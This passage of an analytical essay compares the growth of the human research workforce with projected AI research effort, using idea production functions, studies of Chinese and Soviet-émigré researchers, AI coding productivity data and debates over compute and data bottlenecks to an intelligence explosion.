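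*Rising Skill Supply, Technological Changes, and Innovation* (Gu and Jia, 2025) estimates the combined effect on productivity of a larger supply of skilled workers and two changes in technology, one that made skilled workers more useful in general and one that favoured the research sector. Together, the three raised TFP by 12 percent between 2004 and 2018, or about 0.8 percent a year. The added graduates account for only part of that gain, and the whole gain is small for a country growing as fast as China was.

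Most of these gains probably came from catch-up. Economists cited in VoxChina's *Higher Education and Corporate Innovation* argue that college graduates help firms adopt new technology, while workers with less education mainly help them imitate existing technology. Both count as catch-up if the technology is already in use abroad. The expansion also supplied frontier research through students who went abroad. Every 100 additional graduates in China led to 3.6 more Chinese graduate students in the United States, though these included master's students, many of whom never do research.

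### Talent that never reached research

The Chinese and Soviet studies begin with people who had already become researchers or graduates. People who could have become researchers but never did are harder to study, because nobody knows who they are. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) studies contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose ability was measured when they were teenagers. The Olympiad sets the same difficult problems to contestants from many countries and records each one's score.

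*The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) describes a study that followed the careers of thousands of people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point went with a higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, being widely cited and winning a Fields Medal, the field's highest honour. Scores at 17 or 18 therefore give some indication of the ability to advance mathematics decades later.

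Contestants from low-income countries later published 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Their papers therefore received about a third fewer citations each.

A high score might itself help someone succeed, for instance by helping them get into a better university. In an appendix, Agarwal and Gaule say they can't test for this directly. Such an effect would weaken the link between talent and later success, but it would not remove the gap between people with equal scores. A contestant who reached a given score with poor schooling may also have been more talented than one who reached it after years of coaching. If so, comparing people with equal scores understates what the world lost.

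The findings are some evidence that expansion in poorer countries need not lower researchers' average ability, although Ekerdt and Wu estimated that expansion did so in the United States. But a few hundred contestants a year can't show how common such missed talent is, and most research depends on skills other than solving olympiad problems.

Better opportunities for this group would add less research if its members had to compete for a fixed number of jobs. When a brilliant mathematician from a poor country takes a job in Boston, the world gains only the difference between her work and that of the person who would otherwise have been hired. If her own country builds a department around her instead, the world gains all of her work.

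### When collaboration with China became harder

A sudden loss of research partners is a test in the opposite direction. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties, particularly with China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, followed more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2015 to 2021. They compared those who had worked with people in China before the investigations with those whose foreign partners were in other countries.

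After the investigations began, the output of scientists with Chinese partners declined relative to that of the others. The decline was clearer when the economists took citations into account, and larger in fields with more NIH money and more American–Chinese collaboration. According to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, scientists said in interviews that they were reluctant to start or continue projects with people in China, and that they had lost access to talented people, laboratories and equipment.

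If Chinese partners had mainly competed with American scientists, fewer partnerships should have left the Americans unharmed or better off. The Americans' losses suggest that the two sides contributed different things. Similarly, Americans who wrote papers with Soviet émigrés escaped the decline among their colleagues. But the study covers individuals, and some of their losses may have been offset by gains among scientists without Chinese ties, who could have used the freed money or journal space.

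Evidence on whole fields makes this less likely. In the fields that the investigations affected most, both the United States and China published less in 2019 and 2020 relative to the rest of the world. But the pandemic complicates the comparison. China closed its borders in 2020 and laboratories in both countries turned to COVID-19, so scientists with Chinese partners might have fared worse than others even without the NIH investigations. The 2019 figures are more informative, though investigations that began in 2018 had little time to affect papers by then.

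### Displacement and the world frontier

In the American mathematics studies, newcomers displaced people who did similar work and relied on the same posts or students. In the Chinese expansion, firms hired more workers and increased their research budgets as graduates arrived, so newcomers could gain without others losing. Even where posts were scarce, working directly with the newcomers softened the effect, but only a small group did so.

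The Soviet study is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a country adds researchers. The number of mathematicians fell slightly in the leading American departments and rose by only 2 percent across all doctoral departments. The influx mostly changed who the researchers were, with little effect on their total number, which is R in the idea production function. Jones's equation would predict little extra output from that unless the newcomers were much better. The influx also coincided with the sudden arrival of a large stock of unfamiliar ideas.

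Displacement also does not measure the duplication parameter λ. A mathematician who leaves for Wall Street stops making mathematical discoveries, which lowers R but is little evidence of how much the remaining researchers' work overlaps. The émigrés were already doing mathematics before they moved, so their arrival in America did not increase the number of mathematicians in the world.

The roughly 8 million researchers the world added between 1991 and 2023 all had jobs, because agencies count only people who do. China created millions of those jobs and increased its spending even faster. A job shortage like the one in American mathematics therefore can't have held back these researchers' output in the same way, although it may have kept other capable people out of research.

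Competition for readers is a more plausible worldwide limit. Journals publish many more papers than in 2000, but a leading scientist can still read only a few each week. Two findings fit this account. Chu and Evans found that the most cited papers take a larger share of attention in bigger fields, and the Soviet evidence shows that losses were greater in countries that shared their journals with others. Mathematics may be an unusually bad case because its main scarce resource is the attention of other experts, whereas a chemist can find uses for a new material without waiting for the leaders of the field to notice it.

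These comparisons also miss part of any worldwide gain, because a theorem or drug that helps every country raises output in both the exposed group and the comparison group, and the subtraction removes it. The growth models are about this shared benefit. Borjas and Doran looked for signs of it outside mathematics and found very few. Soviet papers received 0.03 percent of other fields' citations to mathematics in 1978 and 0.07 percent in 2007. Their database had matched only 16 percent of Soviet papers from the late 1980s, against 59 percent of American ones. Correcting for that would raise the later share to about a quarter of 1 percent.

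## What the expansion says about adding AI researchers

The world's research workforce has tripled since 1990, but productivity at the frontier has not grown any faster. A sceptic could argue that if 8 million extra researchers made no visible difference, then millions of AI researchers (AI systems that do the work of human scientists and engineers) should disappoint too.

Several recent writers reach similar conclusions, mostly by pointing to bottlenecks and friction. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, criticised the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that can do AI research improves itself faster and faster. He compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since other changes may have mattered as much as raw power. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement*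 predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because more agents and computing power bring more loss and repetition. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the bottlenecks structural and doubts that faster model development would remove them. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), a philosophy journal article, argues that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

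The growth of the research workforce since 1990 gives these writers' view less support than it seems to. Jones's equation predicts steady growth from steady hiring, which is what happened, and a burst of growth only from a sudden jump in the number of researchers. The history is therefore evidence about AI researchers only to the extent that adding them would resemble that hiring in size, speed and kind.

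### How fast the two workforces grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They accept that steady progress has needed more and more research effort, but calculate that human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine several trends to estimate that the number of AI researchers of a fixed ability could grow 25-fold a year. Each year, developers used about 4.5 times as much computing power to train their largest models, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. Together, these trends are equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in computing power for training. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers could use the whole gain to run models of the same ability with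 a tenth of the computing power. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, which brings the total to 25-fold.

Their headline comparison exaggerates the gap. They write that AI effort grows "more than 500x faster" than human effort, and their table gives 600 times, which is 2,400 percent divided by 4 percent. A workforce growing 4 percent a year takes 82 years to grow 25-fold, which AI effort does in one year, so a fairer figure is about 80.

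The 25 is uncertain too. One study they cite, on board games, supports their assumption about running costs. Another, on language models, implies that ten times more effective training makes a model only about three times cheaper to run, in which case AI effort would grow 8-fold a year. Actual prices support the higher figure, since the cost of reaching a given score on a standard knowledge test fell 500-fold in less than three years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects newer estimates, most of them higher. One puts growth in the total number of AI chips at 3.3-fold a year. Two others put the yearly gain from algorithms at 3.5-fold and 10-fold, though another finds no more than 2.5-fold.

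The comparison is also slightly uneven, because it adjusts AI effort for better software and hardware but counts human researchers by headcount, even though their tools improve every year too. If better tools made each person 5 percent more productive a year, AI effort would still grow nearly 40 times as fast as human effort.

| | Growth per year | Time to triple |
|---|---|---|
| World researchers, 1991–2023 | 3.5% | 32 years |
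| Chinese researchers, 1991–2022 | 6% | 19 years |
| AI effort, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 8 months |
| AI effort, trend as of 2025 | 25-fold | 4 months |

Fast growth from a tiny base adds little, so these rates matter only once AI does a large share of the world's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match total human research effort within two decades, and possibly within a few years. Their conservative scenario covers the decade after that and assumes developers can no longer do larger training runs. If AI effort then equalled that of 12 million people and grew 5-fold in a year, it would gain the equivalent of 48 million researchers, six times as many as the world added between 1991 and 2023.

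### What a sudden jump would do

With γ at 1/3, a tenfold increase in researchers eventually raises the stock of ideas to 2.15 times what it would otherwise have been, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 10 times. At the old pace of 1 percent a year, a tenfold gain in ideas would take about 230 years. The duplication parameter λ determines how much of the gain comes early. The table shows a thousandfold jump in researchers overnight, after which their number resumes growing by 3 percent a year.

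| | Idea growth just after the jump | Ideas relative to old path, 1 year on | 10 years on | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 3 | 1,000% a year | 3.1 | 6.4 | 10 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 | 32% a year | 1.3 | 3.0 | 10 |
| λ = 0.25, β = 0.75 | 5.6% a year | 1.05 | 1.5 | 10 |

All three rows fit the past three decades equally well, because λ/β is 1/3 in each. But a thousandfold increase in researchers would transform the world within a year under the top row's values and produce a long boom under the bottom row's.

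MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same equation with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, values they take from Bloom and colleagues. They ask what it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade, and answer that research effort would have to roughly double every year, a thousandfold increase in all. Solving the equation in continuous time gives a higher requirement, about 2,700-fold. The difference hardly matters to their argument, because effort grows ten million-fold over the decade in their conservative scenario. By their calculation this produces more than 300 years of progress, and by the continuous version about 280. (In one passage they put the lower end of their range at ten billion-fold, but their own table supports only ten million.)

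The shape of the equation matters far more than these details. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Philip Trammell with an alternative in which researchers do the easily divided work first, and progress is increasingly limited by experiments that can only run one after another. Each tenfold increase in researchers then adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. After a ten-million-fold increase, ideas would grow by about 20 percent a year, more than ten times the usual rate.

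But effort takes the whole decade to reach that level. With effort growing 5-fold each year, this version yields about 70 years of progress over the decade, or only about 35 if ideas also get harder to find, with β at 2.4. Either would be the fastest decade of progress on record, but both fall short of 100 years of progress.

We can't tell from the human record which version is right. A ten-million-fold increase is nearly 15 triplings. The world's research workforce has tripled once since 1991, and American research effort has tripled fewer than three times since the 1930s. Nobody knows whether a curve fitted to so few triplings would hold over nearly 15.

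### What carries over from human researchers

If ideas get harder to find because people found the easy ones first, they get harder for AI to find too. For example, if a chemical reaction wastes energy for physical reasons, adding researchers will not change that. β could still be lower for AI if human institutions account for part of its measured value.

Duplication might be worse with AI researchers than with people, because copies of one AI model have learned the same things in the same way and may tend to have the same ideas. The human expansion brought in people with different training, such as the Soviet mathematicians. But developers can give each copy different instructions or material to study, and a central program could assign problems so that no two copies work on the same one, which no one does for human science. λ could therefore be higher or lower for AI than for people.

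Limits on attention apply only partly to AI researchers, because an AI system could read every paper in its field. But if people still decide which results to trust, fund and put into production, the extra output will have to wait for their attention.

### What may not carry over

Ekerdt and Wu found that American researchers became less able on average as their numbers grew, whereas copies of an AI model are all as good as the original. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ for AI researchers would be closer to 1 than the 0.75 they assume, because about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is due to this fall in ability.

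Copying also lets a developer run many copies of its best AI researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, though the most obvious measure of this is citations, which tend to accumulate for researchers who are already famous. They also mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. If research resembles that game, a few thousand copies of an outstanding AI researcher could achieve more than a much larger number of average ones, and headcount would be a poor measure of what either group could achieve.

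Adding AI researchers takes almost no training time. China waited four years for the first graduates of its university expansion, but a developer that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has chips for. Copies also don't need faculty posts or visas, and they share a language and a location, or at least a network. AI researchers at the same company could see all of each other's results immediately, so their work would avoid the neglect that Chinese chemistry met in the United States. It is less clear whether other scientists would trust those results.

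These differences all suggest that an AI researcher would contribute more than the human record implies, while the differences in equipment and data suggest it would contribute less.

### Thinking without laboratories

Human researchers can do physical work, and most of those added after 1990 also got a laboratory and a budget. At Chinese universities, for example, research spending per researcher rose about fivefold between 2000 and 2021. The human expansion is therefore a test of adding people together with equipment. An AI researcher comes with computing power, but it can't run a chemical reactor or recruit patients for a trial unless someone supplies the labor, laboratory and budget.

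MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort, and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3. The weights come from labour's share of American research spending. If the physical part stays fixed, making progress ten times faster takes about four times as much extra thinking as before, which is a small obstacle when thinking grows a millionfold.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. It is 1 in this formula, and 0 when inputs only work in fixed proportions, like a bicycle frame and its wheels. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking would raise total research effort at most 3.3-fold if equipment stayed fixed.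 With an elasticity of 0.25, the limit is 1.5-fold. If λ is 0.75, idea growth would then rise by at most a factor of 2.5 in the first case and about a third in the second, however many AI researchers there were.

Equipment would not stay fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI would design better experiments, that simulations could replace some physical tests, and that people would move from desk research into laboratories until robots could take over. They also argue that the slowest field does not limit overall progress, so mathematics and computer science could produce a century's worth of advances even if medicine made no progress.

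That last argument works for a list of discoveries but less well for living standards. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did. If theorems became almost free, additional ones would add little to income, and most spending would go to things that AI had not made cheaper.

Counting AI effort in human hours can be misleading. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 300 billion hours to match what it did in a year, or more than ten years of work by every researcher in the world. AlphaFold was a great advance, but few people would say it moved science forward by a decade. Laboratories would never have worked out most of those structures, because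 few were worth the cost, and a predicted shape is only one step towards a drug.

### More code, few more releases

AI has added more effort in software than in any other field so far, so software is the best place to compare effort with results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task unsupervised.

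The table shows how much a developer's output grew after the developer adopted every type of tool. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to accept changes into the main project, and a release is a version that users can install.

| Stage | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
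| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. This shows that values well below 1 occur in practice, though the elasticity between thinking and equipment in science may be different.

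Demirer and colleagues also studied four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces. A larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people take time to discover them. The same question applies to the world's extra scientific papers.

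Developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, and those who did may have been starting a busy period anyway, though tests with non-AI tools showed no sign of this. The data cover mainly public projects and leave out software that companies write for their own use. The number of releases does not measure their quality. Demirer and colleagues warn that the estimates may not apply outside software.

They also describe tools that work alongside people. An AI that could write code, review it and plan launches would remove the bottleneck they measured. Their data are therefore better evidence about partial automation, the current situation, than about AI that replaces whole research teams.

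### Why AI research might differ from other science

When AI researchers improve AI software, they make AI researchers better or cheaper to run, whereas a human chemist's discovery does not produce more chemists. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do all AI research, software could plausibly improve faster and faster even if nobody built more chips.

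Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback has to be to sustain itself. They measure the ability of AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their calculation follows a small increase in research effort around the loop:

- 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient.
- Algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient raise the index by about 0.065 points.
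- If each extra index point makes AI research about 15 percent more productive, 0.065 points add 1 percent to research effort, and the loop starts again at full strength.

Above 15 percent, each round is larger than the last and progress accelerates without more people or chips, while below it the boost fades.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said that AI had made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when coding agents gave little clear benefit, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent a point. At that rate, 1 percent more effort leads to only 0.56 percent more effort in return. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4-fold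 to 2-fold, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent a point.

The threshold is also uncertain. It is 15 percent if research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the engineers' 9 percent. But research effort may also be growing faster now, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

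Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself for now but is getting stronger. In a METR (2026) note on the findings, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a feedback loop can pass its threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, much as an epidemic starts growing before hospitals fill. A lack of visible acceleration would then be weak evidence against AI feedback, just as it is weak evidence about the human expansion.

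AI research differs most from science as a whole in the first step of the loop. In the long run, 1 percent more research effort improves AI algorithms by about 1 percent, compared with about a third of a percent for technology in Jones's benchmark for the whole economy. The field is young, and a program can test a change to an algorithm within hours or days. If AI researchers could improve only technologies like those in the rest of the economy, the gain per round would be a third as large, and the threshold for self-sustaining growth would be three times as high.

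### Whether computing power is the laboratory

AI research needs little bench work, but its experiments run on chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. AI companies have multiplied their staff and computing power together, so their record, like that of China's universities, makes it hard to separate the effect of more people from the effect of more equipment.

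Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated from company data that the return to research effort is close to 1 when effort includes both staff and computing power. If computing power accounts for two thirds of effort and stops growing, the return to thinking alone is only about a third as large, far too small for software to sustain its own acceleration. They propose testing this by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much progress each makes.

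In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily thinking replaces computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Some algorithmic improvements also work only in larger models. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, a million AI researchers might find better methods that nobody had enough computing power to use.

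AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI researchers cut one of them to almost nothing, training takes about half as much computing power and further progress on that stage barely helps. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts of progress, especially where a program can easily check results. They also think it plausible that AI will get much better at AI research and other easily checked tasks without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. Progress in AI software could then accelerate dramatically while measured productivity growth stayed normal.

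### The dispute over data

Human newcomers learned to do research from a few textbooks and a few years of practice, and many went on to collect their own data. Current AI systems need far more examples to learn a skill, so a lack of data could hold them back even with plentiful computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, including better filtering of text and better practice problems.

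In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that improving software means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, so an intelligence explosion does not depend on an ever larger supply of data. He still expects two slowdowns. Companies now use human experts to improve their data, and once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to create better examples from scratch. AI also learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations, and nobody will have written any for the methods it invents.

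Davidson thinks these handicaps would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress still accelerates as long as the handicap stays about the same size. To cancel the acceleration in this example, the factor of 1.5 would have to double at each step. Davidson gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but they concern systems that do not exist yet. He would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the length of the explosion.

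He concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research at all, since there are few recorded examples of good research judgement. He also thinks a shortage of computing power, rather than data, could very plausibly block a software explosion.

The remaining dispute is about how AI would learn everything else. Davidson expects an AI that is superhuman at AI research to invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than people do. He argues that learning methods often transfer well between subjects. The program that mastered chess also mastered Go, and a design that engineers developed for text also works for images and sound. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news report on the debate, says that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn this efficiently. Optimists reply that this must be possible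 because humans already do it.

Even if such a method exists, a sceptic may doubt that it would have anything to learn from. People get good at most jobs by doing them and seeing what happens, and a simulation helps only if its designers already know what counts as success. Companies may also refuse to share their records with a supplier that could help their competitors. Davidson answers that AI companies could pay well for the records, or train a separate system for each customer.

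He calculates that 1,000 people in each existing job could give AI 300 years of experience by recording what they do for four months. That would teach AI what skilled people already know how to do, the equivalent of catch-up. To go beyond catch-up in medicine or materials, AI researchers would need results from experiments that nobody has yet run.
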